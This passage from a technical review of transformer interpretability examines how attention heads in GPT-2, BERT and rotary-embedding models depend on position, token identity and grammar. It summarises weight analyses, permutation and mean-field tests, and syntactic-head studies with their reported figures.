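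He measured the constants on a single sample text and combined the six heads into a weighted tally of recent tokens. This tally was enough to find first-layer neurons that respond to the type of writing. For example, words such as " colour" and " Labour" raise one neuron's activation, while " color" and " Texas" lower it. The approximation is worse for unusual texts. Programming code, for example, changes the sums for heads 0.6 and 0.8, which are sensitive to the proportion of common function words.

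The separation is only approximate in later layers, where the residual stream also contains the output of earlier heads and feed-forward layers. Some of that output carries position information that depends on the text, such as which sentence the token is in, so there is no longer a fixed vector to isolate for each position.

The write-up averages a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts and treats the averages as the position part. This assumes that the content is the same on average at every position. The beginning of a text is an exception, since later heads often attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply, so the analysis leaves out the first few positions.

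The estimates agree with what we know about some later heads. Induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 have nearly uniform kernels, as they should if they match tokens regardless of distance. But an average kernel can't show when a head's use of position depends on the tokens. For example, we couldn't predict from the kernel of previous-token head 4.11 that it has trouble with repeated tokens.

### A head that follows token identity alone

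Head L1H5 of GPT-2 Small attends to words of the same category as the current word, but not to the word itself. In a shuffled list of colours, animals and numbers, " cat" attends to " horse" and " sheep", but not to another " cat". If the list contains no related word, the head attends to the start of the text.

L1H5 is in the second layer, so it could use information from other positions. A short research project, posted informally on a forum, tested this by mean-ablating each earlier component. The attention pattern changed when the token vectors or the first feed-forward layer's output were ablated, but ablating the position vectors or the first attention layer's output had almost no effect. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so the head's input at a position depends almost entirely on the token there.

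The project could therefore treat L1H5 much like a first-layer head. It added each token's vector to the output of the first feed-forward layer for that token, then computed the score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For "red", the highest scores included "Green", "Blue", "Yellow" and "White", but no version of "red" itself.

It isn't obvious how a matrix can do this, because if a head matches similar vectors, the best match for "red" should be "red". The explanation involves the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of W_QK, W_sym = (W_QK + W_QKᵀ) / 2. The rest of W_QK always contributes zero to a token's score with itself, and the project found that the symmetric part alone reproduces the whole behaviour.

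An eigenvector of W_sym is a direction that the matrix only stretches or reverses. Its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, with a negative value for a reversal. If we call the eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and leave out the division by √d, the score between two vectors x and y is:

score = Σₘ λₘ (uₘ · x)(uₘ · y)

When x and y are the same, each product is a square, which can't be negative. So a negative eigenvalue can only lower a token's score with itself, though it raises the score between two tokens whose components along its eigenvector have opposite signs.

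For example, suppose there are just two directions. One indicates that a word is a colour and has an eigenvalue of 1, while the other distinguishes between colours and has an eigenvalue of −2. If "red" is (2, 1) and "blue" is (2, −1), then:

red with blue = 1 · 2 · 2 + (−2) · 1 · (−1) = 6

red with red = 1 · 2 · 2 + (−2) · 1 · 1 = 2

A word such as "dog", which has zero in both directions, scores 0. Colours therefore attend most to other colours, less to themselves and least to unrelated words.

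In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative. This is weak evidence, because about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative too. The count matters less than whether the token vectors have large components along the corresponding eigenvectors.

An intervention gives better evidence. The project multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 or −0.5 and recomputed the scores. As the multiplier fell, tokens scored higher with themselves, while related words still scored highly with each other. The same happens in the toy example. With a multiplier of 0, "red" scores 4 with both itself and "blue", and with −0.5, it scores 5 with itself and 3 with "blue".

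This is good evidence for how the head computes its scores. But the prompts were lists of hand-picked words, so it doesn't show how much the head does in ordinary prose.

### Position as a rotation

Rotary embeddings make the analysis harder because there is no position vector to separate out. We can picture each rotating pair of numbers in a query or key as an arrow on a flat surface, with a length and a direction. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the score in these terms:

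score(i, j) = Σₚ |qₚ| |kₚ| cos((i − j) θₚ + φ_q,ₚ − φ_k,ₚ)

Here |qₚ| and |kₚ| are the lengths of the two arrows for pair p, φ_q,ₚ and φ_k,ₚ are their directions before the rotation, and θₚ is the pair's turn per token. The formula again leaves out the division by √d.

The tokens affect both the lengths and the directions. A change in direction shifts the distance at which a pair contributes most, so tokens and distance interact inside the cosine, and we generally can't write this score as a token part plus a position part. A previous-token head is a special case in which the directions are nearly the same for all tokens, so only distance varies.

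Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that this mixing can also make learning harder. They trained two transformers that differed only in their position encoding to find, for example, the letter three places to the left of "z" in a string. The one with rotary embeddings got 11% right, while the one with a modified encoding, in which tokens affect only the lengths, got 95%.

Even so, the speed of rotation roughly separates position from token matching. The heads described earlier use fast (high-frequency) pairs for position and slow (low-frequency) pairs for matching tokens. A pair that turns by one ten-thousandth of a radian per token still contributes 99.5% of its full strength when the tokens are 1,000 tokens apart.

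The original argument for rotary embeddings was that they make attention scores decline with distance, not that they divide labour in this way. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues showed that scores decline if the queries and keys are constant vectors, but not if they are random. They also showed that a suitable key can put the highest score at any chosen distance, and found that Gemma 7B mostly uses the slow pairs, which they think carry information about meaning.

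Later work broadly supports this division. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, found a similar one using scores based on rearranged inputs. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) adds that when one head has to learn both position and retrieval, each uses some of the head's limited number of pairs, leaving fewer for the other.

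Even slow pairs depend somewhat on distance. Over 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair in the standard design makes about two full turns, which could spoil a match between distant tokens. Llama 3 slows this pair by a factor of about 50. Barbero and colleagues instead stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs in a 2-billion-parameter model. Its predictions got slightly better, which suggests that the model didn't need the position information in those pairs.

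The parameters can also show how much a rotary head could use distance. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, treats W_QK as a matrix that changes with the distance Δ. It equals a fixed matrix W_QK(0) plus the change P(Δ) that the rotation causes, and the measure compares their sizes:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²

‖P(Δ)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of P(Δ), a measure of the matrix's size. The average covers distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the longest text the model accepts. If ρ is zero, the rotation has no effect on the scores at those distances, whatever the input.

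Bento computed ρ for every head in four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74, which fits the idea that induction heads match tokens at any distance. But ρ doesn't identify induction heads well. In the largest model, Mistral-7B, the ten strongest were spread across the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, or about 300 heads.

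Bento stresses that ρ measures capacity rather than use, so a head with a high ρ may still ignore distance on a given text. A low ρ doesn't rule out the use of position either, because earlier layers can write position information into the residual stream, where the head can read it like any other content.

### Models that keep content and position apart

Some models rotate only part of each query and key, so the score is again a sum of two parts that we can examine separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does this for a head that helps to predict brackets. Of the 256 numbers in its queries and keys, 64 rotate. The head's highest attention weight was on the matching opening bracket in 17.6% of cases. This fell to 15.3% with only the unrotated part of the score, and to 0.04% with only the rotated part.

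A second experiment replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key from the same position in another sequence, where the bracket was a different type. The head's average attention to that position fell from 0.18 to 0.06, so its attention to the matching bracket depends mainly on content. But the head usually gives its highest weight to some other token, and these results don't explain why.

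Multi-head latent attention builds this kind of split into every head. The AI company DeepSeek designed it mainly to save memory. When a model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this design instead stores one short compressed vector per token, from which the heads rebuild their values and the content part of their keys. A separate small key carries the rotary position. The score is then:

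score = (content query · content key + rotary query · rotary key) / √d

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that no one had reported an ablation of the separate rotary part, so its effect on performance was unclear. The "content" part of the score may also contain position information, even though it has no rotation applied to it. The model computes the compressed vector from the residual stream, where earlier heads may already have written position information.

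S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, checked for this leak. In July 2026, they reported on a latent-attention model with 114 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a vector. One set of probes read the compressed vector, which has 128 numbers, and another read the full residual stream, which has 512. For position, the probes had to say which of 16 equal stretches of the text a token came from, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. These are the results for layer 12:

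| Property | Compressed vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Token identity | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position | 21.7% | 37.2% |

The compressed vector loses proportionally more of the position information than of the token identity. This is a useful finding, but S and colleagues go further and conclude that the vector is a pure content representation with position accuracy near chance, which seems too strong. An accuracy of 21.7% is more than three times chance, and linear probes can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The residual stream also didn't contain much readable position information to begin with, probably because rotary models never add a position vector to it.

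They also found that all five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, and they suggest that the shared compressed vector encourages induction heads to form in the same layer. This is still a guess, because they trained only one model and had no ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare it with.

The heads are also weak examples. Their induction scores were between 0.19 and 0.25, measured on children's stories instead of repeated random tokens, so the scores may partly reflect attention to plausible next words. The bracket study recomputed attention from the content and rotary parts separately. S and colleagues didn't do this for these heads, though it would have shown directly whether the heads find their sources by content or by position.

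## What do shuffling and averaging the input show?

Reading the weights works best in the first layer, where we know what each vector contains. In later layers, it is often easier to change the input and see how a head responds. If we move words around, a head that follows distance should keep attending to the same positions, while a head that follows the words should attend to their new positions. We can also average a head's attention over a lot of text and look for inputs where it departs from that average. Both methods work in any layer, but neither fully separates the four explanations.

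### Positional and symbolic behaviour

In 2025, Urrutia and colleagues gave exact definitions of the two behaviours. For a fixed destination, L(k, j) is the attention score that source vector k would get at position j. A head acts positionally if L(k, j) depends only on j, so each position keeps its score however we permute the source vectors. It acts symbolically if L(k, j) depends only on k, so each vector keeps its score wherever we move it.

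These definitions apply to one head on one text, with the destination vector held fixed. A positional head may therefore still respond to the destination token. For example, a head that reads the number 3 at the destination and attends three positions back is purely positional, even though it would attend elsewhere if the number were 5.

Take the four tokens " lamp", " cup", " door" and " and", with " and" as the destination. Suppose three heads all give the sources scores of 0, 1 and 3. If we ignore the attention that " and" gives to itself, the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 for all three heads. One head's scores depend only on position, another's only on the source vector, and the mixed head adds half of each. Swapping " lamp" and " door" separates them:

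| Head | Position 1 (" door") | Position 2 (" cup") | Position 3 (" lamp") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A head can be both purely positional and purely symbolic only if it attends to all sources equally. Suppose shuffling moves " door" from position 3 to position 1, where " lamp" was. A positional head would give " door" the score that " lamp" had at position 1, while a symbolic head would give it the same score it had at position 3. For a head to be both, those two original scores must be equal, and the same argument applies to any two sources.

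Urrutia and colleagues proved a version of this for heads that are only close to both. Choose a source and a permutation at random. Let P be the average squared change in a position's score when another vector takes that position, and let S be the average squared change in a vector's score when it moves. P is zero for a positional head and S is zero for a symbolic one. Their exclusion theorem is:

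variance of the attention scores ≤ P + S

The variance, which is 1.56 in the example, covers every source except the destination itself. The positional head has P = 0 and S = 3.11, and the symbolic head has the reverse. The mixed head has 0.78 for each, so its P and S add up to the variance. If P and S were both 0.01, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, and a typical source's weight would be within about 15% of an even share.

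In the weight analysis of GPT-2's first layer, the score is roughly a token part plus a position part. For such a sum, P is twice the variance of the token part and S is twice the variance of the position part.

### Swapping sentences in real models

Twenty sources have more than 10¹⁸ permutations, too many to try. Urrutia and colleagues instead swap two blocks of text at a time and record the average attention weight on each block. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair of weights before the swap and the pair after it. The symbolic score compares the new pair with the old pair in reverse order. Both scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between blocks that originally received very different amounts of attention count more.

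For the swap in the table, the positional head gets a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.10, and the symbolic head gets the reverse. The mixed head gets 0.74 on both, although its original attention was far from uniform. Only two perfect scores would guarantee equal weights, so a head with fairly high scores on both may instead be mixing the two behaviours.

The test prompts contained 256 sentences like "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about which colour one person likes. Each sentence was a block, and the swaps involved nine evenly spaced blocks. Urrutia and colleagues tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

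In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, early heads tended to be more positional and late heads more symbolic. But the scores also depended on which sentence the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated when it was the first sentence, and positional behaviour gradually came to predominate as the relevant sentence moved towards the end. Labelling a head "symbolic" from one kind of prompt would therefore be misleading.

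They also scored each rotary pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally, which extends Barbero and colleagues' observations of particular heads to whole models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a related result from two Pythia models and a Llama model, where heads with higher previous-token scores tended to have more of their rotary content in the part that distinguishes direction, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53.

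The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues interpret as uniform attention. This is surprising, because previous-token heads rely on those pairs. Averaging over blocks may partly explain this. The fastest pair makes a full turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one of the sentences, so its peaks and troughs would mostly cancel within each block.

Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights. At the end of the question, a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the question, outside the 256 sentences. It still gets a positional and a symbolic score, based on the little attention that falls on the sentences.

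### Tasks that need both behaviours

Head 12.0 of the same Gemma model scored high on both measures overall. Most of the strength of its keys was in slow pairs, but some was spread over a wide range of faster ones. This makes it more like the mixed head in the example than like a head with uniform attention.

Some tasks require this mixture. In the "partial induction" task, a model sees pairs such as a3, b7, a5 and c2, followed by a lone a, and has to return the latest pair that begins with a, which is a5. If we swapped a3 and a5, the correct answer would become a3, but a purely symbolic head would produce the same output as before. A purely positional head would keep attending to the same place even if we moved the answer elsewhere.

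Urrutia and colleagues proved that one simple head can solve the task with two rotary pairs, one of which doesn't rotate at all. Its score is:

score = letter match + cos(θ · distance)

The angle θ has to be small enough that the distance term never outweighs a letter match. The head then chooses among matching letters by recency. In the experiments, one-layer models with a single rotary pair failed, while those with two pairs succeeded if θ was not too large. The recency preference in the two-layer model's induction head suggests that it combines matching and distance in a similar way.

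### Training and longer inputs

In May 2026, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, studied how these behaviours develop during training. They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles:

- In the number task, the last token gives the number of steps to count back, and the model continues from wherever it lands until it reaches a letter. For "d n 2 3 1", it goes back one step to 3, then three steps to d.
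- In the letter task, the second character of the last token identifies the next pair by its first character. For "c2 g5 bc ab", the model goes from ab to bc, then to c2.

Both scores started high in every layer because random weights give nearly uniform attention. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. The number task needed positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the later layers. The model learned one-step problems first, then longer chains as more positional heads appeared. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, and accuracy rose for all chain lengths at almost the same time.

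This timing doesn't show that purity causes accuracy. Also, each step in the puzzles is purely positional or purely symbolic, so the puzzles probably favour pure heads more than partial induction does.

The number task also shows that a head's attention pattern doesn't fully describe its algorithm. The positional heads attend to the position the number indicates, but they copy the token there only if it is a letter. In one example, the heads in layers 1 and 2 attended to the right position but copied nothing. The head in layer 3 copied the letter once an earlier layer had moved it there. Permutation tests on attention would classify all three heads as positional but would not detect that they copy only letters.

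The researchers trained the models on sequences of 17 tokens, then tested them on longer ones made by adding irrelevant tokens at the start. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850 tokens, but the model for the number task barely generalised to longer inputs.

Urrutia and colleagues explain this with the gap between a head's highest attention score and its second highest. They constructed a head for each task from a single rotary pair and derived an upper limit on the gap for an input of n tokens:

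counting back: gap ≤ 2π² / n²

matching letters: gap ≤ 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

Here ω is a full turn divided by the number of letters, and θ is the pair's turn per token. For counting back, the limit falls from 0.068 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100, because a longer text is more likely to contain a wrong distance at which the wave nearly returns to its peak. For matching eight letters with a slow pair that turns by 0.0027 radians per token, the limit falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. This explanation is plausible, but real heads can combine several pairs, as previous-token heads do.

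The researchers also gave one-step versions of the tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned off. At a length of 100, the three models got 66–86% of the letter problems right but only 6–8% of the number problems. This is weaker evidence about attention heads, because the researchers didn't look inside the models. They had also selected models that scored at least 85% on short letter problems, but set no such requirement for number problems.

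### What "symbolic" includes

The definition of "symbolic" concerns source vectors, which in later layers contain much more than the token's identity, so "symbolic" does not mean "based on token identity". In the induction circuit, for example, the vector at " lamp" also contains information about the " purple" before it. If we move the whole vector, that information moves with it, and the induction head counts as symbolic. But if we move only the word " lamp" in the text, the model computes a new vector without that information, and the head stops attending to " lamp".

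A source vector can also contain a word's grammatical role, so a head that attends to a word because it is the subject of a sentence can count as symbolic. So can a head that attends to whatever the model is about to predict, because the prediction is in the destination vector, which doesn't change. The test can therefore separate distance from the other three explanations, but not those three from each other.

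Taken literally, the definition makes every GPT-2 head symbolic, even previous-token heads. GPT-2's residual stream contains the position vectors, so moving a source vector also moves its position information. Swapping the text instead avoids this problem because the model recomputes the vectors for their new positions.

The experiments with names and colours swapped text, so they don't measure exactly what the definitions describe. In a causal model, a moved sentence has different text before it, which may also change its vectors.

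### Comparing a head with its own average

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, use averages instead of swaps. They run a model on about two million tokens of web text. For each pair of vocabulary entries s and t, they average the total attention that a destination s gives to all copies of t in its context. Dividing by the average number of copies gives a rate per copy, W(s, t). For a new text with n(t) copies of t, the predicted attention is:

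predicted weight on t = n(t) · W(s, t) / Σᵤ n(u) · W(s, u)

Suppose the destination is " lamp", and the rates are 0.1 for " the" and 0.3 for " purple". If the context contains two copies of " the" and one of " purple", in any order, the prediction is 0.4 for the two copies of " the" together and 0.6 for " purple".

Combining these weights with each token's average value gives a predicted output for the head. The mean-field deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted outputs. It is 0 if the two outputs point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. A head can deviate because it attends to unexpected sources or because the sources have unusual values. Adler and colleagues split the deviation exactly into these two parts.

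To rank the heads of GPT-2 Small, they average each head's actual and predicted outputs over many contexts for each destination token before comparing them. These are some of the results:

| Kind of head | Heads | Rank out of 144 (1 = largest deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves information about absolute position | 1.8, 1.2, 1.3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 | 9, 15, 17 |
| Promotes names | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | 11, 12, 18 |
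| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Near the bottom |
| Previous-token | 0.7, 1.0, 2.3, 2.5 | Near the bottom |

Separating the effects of attention and values helps distinguish heads with similar ranks. About 60% of the three induction heads' deviation came from unexpected attention, whereas more than half of the name heads' deviation came from unusual values.

Duplicate-token heads rank low because they attend to copies of the destination token, and an average for each pair of tokens captures that rule. Previous-token heads rank low for a different reason. Their average doesn't predict where they attend in any one text, but the errors largely cancel when we average over many texts. A low rank therefore doesn't mean that a head's attention follows token identity. It also doesn't mean that the head is unimportant, since induction relies on previous-token heads.

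A high rank doesn't prove that a head does induction either, since position heads rank at the top. The ranking also understates induction heads, because ordinary text has few exact repeats. When Adler and colleagues repeated passages of web text, the deviations of heads 5.1, 7.2, 7.10 and 6.9 rose by 0.48 to 0.64, more than those of any other heads.

The measure can also miss ordinary uses of context. In GPT-2, the average deviation was 0.29 for both natural text and random tokens. But shuffling the context raised the loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, by 2.53 for natural text and only 0.20 for random tokens. The deviation on random tokens probably reflects how unusual they are compared with the web text used to compute the averages.

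### Early training

Adler and colleagues also replaced attention with these predictions in Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They tested 19 checkpoints of each of three models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced attention in every head, but only where the destination token was one of the 1,000 most common, which make up about 65% of the text.

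For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement had almost no effect on the loss, even though the loss fell by more than 3 over that period. Almost nothing the models had learned by then depended on word order or on attention specific to one context. After about step 128, the replacement began to increase the loss, and this increase grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form in these models.

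The early match can be explained by nearly uniform attention, which is easy to predict from an average, so it doesn't mean that the heads were already following token identity. At the start of training, a typical head's attention rate varied across tokens by a factor of only about 1.5, as random weights would produce. By the end it varied by a factor of more than 20. Nearly uniform attention also explains why both scores start high in the number and letter tasks.

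In the 160-million-parameter model, heads with high induction scores began to show larger deviations at step 512, when the correlation between induction score and deviation was 0.37. The correlation peaked at 0.71 around the time induction heads formed, then fell somewhat as other heads that use context developed.

### When distance looks like a preference for certain words

Averages can also suggest that a head prefers certain word pairs when it attends by distance. Suppose a head always attends to the previous token. In the corpus, " the" comes directly before " lamp" 30% of the time and appears 20 times in an average context, so each copy of " the" receives an average of 0.3 / 20 = 0.015 of the attention from " lamp". The token " purple" comes directly before " lamp" only 2% of the time, but it appears just 0.1 times in an average context, so each copy receives 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

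On average, " lamp" attends to " purple" 13 times as much as to " the", even though the head's attention doesn't depend on which word is there. The difference comes entirely from how people write.

Some heads attend more strongly between certain pairs of tokens because of the tokens themselves, as Kamoda and colleagues found for head 0.7 of GPT-2. A pure previous-token head would show a similar pattern in its corpus averages. Recomputing the averages on shuffled text would help to tell the two apart, because the pattern should disappear if the head attends only by distance but remain if it depends on the tokens.

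## When does a head follow grammar rather than distance or particular words?

A head that attends at a fixed distance can seem to follow grammar, because words that depend on each other are often neighbours. But researchers have found heads that pick out one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object, far more reliably than any fixed distance would. No single head does this for all grammatical relations, and even the most reliable heads are also affected by which words are in the sentence.

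### Scoring a head against a parse

Most of this research uses dependency grammar, in which every word except one depends on another word, its parent. (Linguists usually call the parent the "head", but here "head" means an attention head.) In "The old chef slowly tasted the soup", "chef" and "soup" depend on "tasted" as its subject and object. "Slowly" also depends on "tasted", "old" depends on "chef", and each "the" depends on its noun. A word can keep its role when its position changes. In "That soup, the chef tasted", "soup" comes first but is still the object.

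To score an attention head, researchers run the model on sentences with known dependencies. For each word, they treat the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess:

accuracy on a relation = correct guesses / examples of that relation

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used all the weights instead of only the largest:

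dependency alignment = attention between words in a dependency / all attention

The direction of attention also matters. Many of the early studies used BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words and has no causal mask, so either word of a pair can attend to the other. The heads that best match grammatical relations mostly attend from the dependent to its parent, probably because a word has only one parent but can have several dependents.

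### A previous-token head with the top score

Suppose a head always attends to the previous word. In the sentence about the chef, it links six pairs of words, and three of them are dependencies: "old chef", "slowly tasted" and "the soup". Its dependency alignment is 0.5, even though it doesn't use grammar.

Vig and Belinkov measured how closely attention heads in GPT-2 Small aligned with grammatical dependencies in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The highest-scoring head, at 0.42, was 4.11, the same previous-token head that feeds the induction heads. In those sentences, the previous token had a 42% chance of being in a dependency with the current one, so distance accounts for the whole score.

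They also measured how much each head's attention varies between sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Head 4.11 scored 0.004, the lowest of all 144 heads. A score this low is good evidence that a head attends by position, but a high score is not evidence that a head follows grammar, since an induction head's attention also changes with the text.

Analysts usually separate grammar from distance by comparing a head with a fixed-offset baseline. For each grammatical relation, they find the most common distance between the two words and check how often that distance alone picks out the right word. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than this baseline. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time.

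They applied these rules to the part of translation models that reads the source sentence. In an English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the best fixed offset. The best head for getting from a noun to its adjective was right 74% of the time, only slightly more often than the best fixed offset, at 72%.

The result also depended on the training data. The best head for getting from a verb to its subject scored 45% against a baseline of 35% in this model, and 77% against 45% in one trained on film subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles contain more first- and second-person subjects, so the model has to attend more to the subject to translate the verb correctly.

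### Specialists, but no general parser

Two other studies from 2019 used similar baselines on BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested the 144 heads of the smaller version on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tested the 384 heads of the larger version on a different set of sentences. These are their accuracies for the best head and the best fixed offset:

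| Relation | Clark: head | Clark: offset | Htut: head | Htut: offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the soup") | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% |
| Object ("tasted … soup") | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% |
| Subject ("chef … tasted") | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Adjective ("old chef") | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% |

The heads for determiners and objects are far more accurate than a guess based on distance alone, while the heads for adjectives are only slightly more accurate. High accuracy can be especially misleading when the related words are usually the same distance apart. Clark and colleagues' highest score was 99.1%, for linking a verb to its particle, as in "gave up", but always guessing the word at a fixed offset scored 91.4%.

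Choosing the best of 384 heads would raise the score somewhat even if all of them were guessing, so Htut and colleagues made the same selection in a copy of BERT with random weights. Its best head scored only 12.9% for objects, so luck can't explain a score of 86.4%.

Neither study found a head that handles grammar in general. Across all relations, Clark and colleagues' best head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's attention weights. These were only slightly better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, even though the method, unlike the baseline, was given the correct root.

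All the heads together provide much more information than any single head. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the attention weights of all 144 heads with information about the words, and it found the right parent for 77% of words. But a trained classifier can use information that the model itself doesn't.

Beating a fixed-offset baseline also doesn't prove that a head follows grammar, because the baseline allows only one distance. A head that attends from each noun to the nearest verb before it would find the correct verb for many objects, at varying distances, using only word class and recency. This rule fails on sentences like "She handed the man who sneezed a tissue", where the nearest verb before "tissue" is "sneezed" but "tissue" is the object of "handed". Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so they barely affect an average score.

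Distance also affects structural probes, which are meant to reconstruct the parse from the residual stream rather than from attention. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found that two properties of a grammatical relation predict most of the difference in accuracy between relations: the typical size and variability of the distance between its two words, and the diversity of its parent words.

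### Changing the words

A fixed-offset baseline does nothing to rule out token identity. A head might link "tasted" and "soup" because the two words often occur together, whatever their roles in the sentence. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, designed two controls for this, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa:

- Random word substitution changes one word of the pair into another part of speech, which makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps most of its meaning. For example, "members introduced legislation" becomes "members introduction legislation".
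- Random label matching leaves the sentence alone but pairs one of the words with an unrelated word and labels the pair as, say, a subject and its verb.

A head that follows grammar should do badly on both. Ma and colleagues ranked heads by their accuracy on correct examples and then moved heads down the ranking if they also scored highly on the controls. They tested the five top-ranked heads for each of five relations and counted a guess as correct if the right word was among the three with the most attention. They also made a test set of rare pairs, replacing one word with another of the same part of speech that seldom occurs with its partner. These are the average results for BERT with the standard scoring method:

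| Test set | Heads ranked without controls | Heads ranked with both controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Rare word pairs | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Wrong part of speech | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Unrelated words | 18.2% | 10.2% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that common scoring methods favour heads that highlight frequent word pairs, whether or not the words are grammatically related. The best evidence is that accuracy falls from 54.0% to 41.4% for rare pairs, even though the grammar stays the same, so the words themselves must matter.

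The other two tests are harder to interpret. A reader can still tell who introduced what in "members introduction legislation", so a head that links those words may be recovering the intended grammar from the rest of the sentence. The 18.2% for unrelated words is also not far above chance, since three random guesses in a 25-word sentence would include the labelled word about 12% of the time.

The controls made the rankings much more stable. Ma and colleagues split their sentences by length, number of clauses and distance between the two words, then ranked all 144 heads on each subset. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 without the controls and from 0.75 to 0.96 with both. An analyst who skips the controls could pick different "grammatical" heads just by using longer sentences.

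### Do grammatical heads ignore meaning?

If a head followed only grammar, it would give the same attention to a verb's object whether or not the sentence made sense. Cognitive scientists call a process encapsulated when information from outside it, such as whether a sentence makes sense, can't affect it. McGee and Blank (2024) tested this in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*.

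The first search for specialist heads covered BERT and GPT-2 Small, with fixed-offset baselines for comparison. In GPT-2 Small, head 2.8 linked objects to their verbs with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the baseline, and head 4.3 linked verbs to their subjects with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 48.7%. These results are evidence that specialist heads also exist in a model with a causal mask.

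For each relation, they then wrote 50 pairs of sentences with the same structure, one plausible and one not, such as "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". The object is the last word in both, so its distance from the verb doesn't change. In six of the seven cases, attention between the two words of the relation was lower in the implausible sentences. The exception was indirect objects in BERT.

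Each implausible sentence also contained a lure, a word that would make sense in the role but doesn't fill it. "Sculpture" is the lure in the example, because guides show people sculptures. In four of the seven cases, attention to or from the lure was higher in the implausible sentences.

McGee and Blank also report that in the implausible sentences, the object heads linked the lure to the verb more strongly than they linked the real object. They suggest that meaning may sometimes override grammar. Distance could also explain the result. The lure, "sculpture", is two words after "showed", which is the most common distance for an object, and the real object is four words after it. In GPT-2, the same head was also the best one for indirect objects. "Sculpture" is the indirect object here, so attending from it to the verb may not be a mistake.

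Comparing plausible and implausible sentences avoids these problems, but McGee and Blank acknowledge that plausible combinations are also more common in training data. The heads may therefore be responding to familiar word pairs rather than to meaning. They propose testing sentences that are plausible but unusual, such as one in which the guide shows the visitor a cyanotype.

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, looked for heads that respond to how plausibly a noun and a verb go together, whether or not the two are grammatically related. The sentences contained phrases like "the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered", where "plate" is the object of "shattered" and "cup" has no direct grammatical link to it. Other versions replaced "plate" with "letter" or "cup" with "tie", neither of which can shatter.

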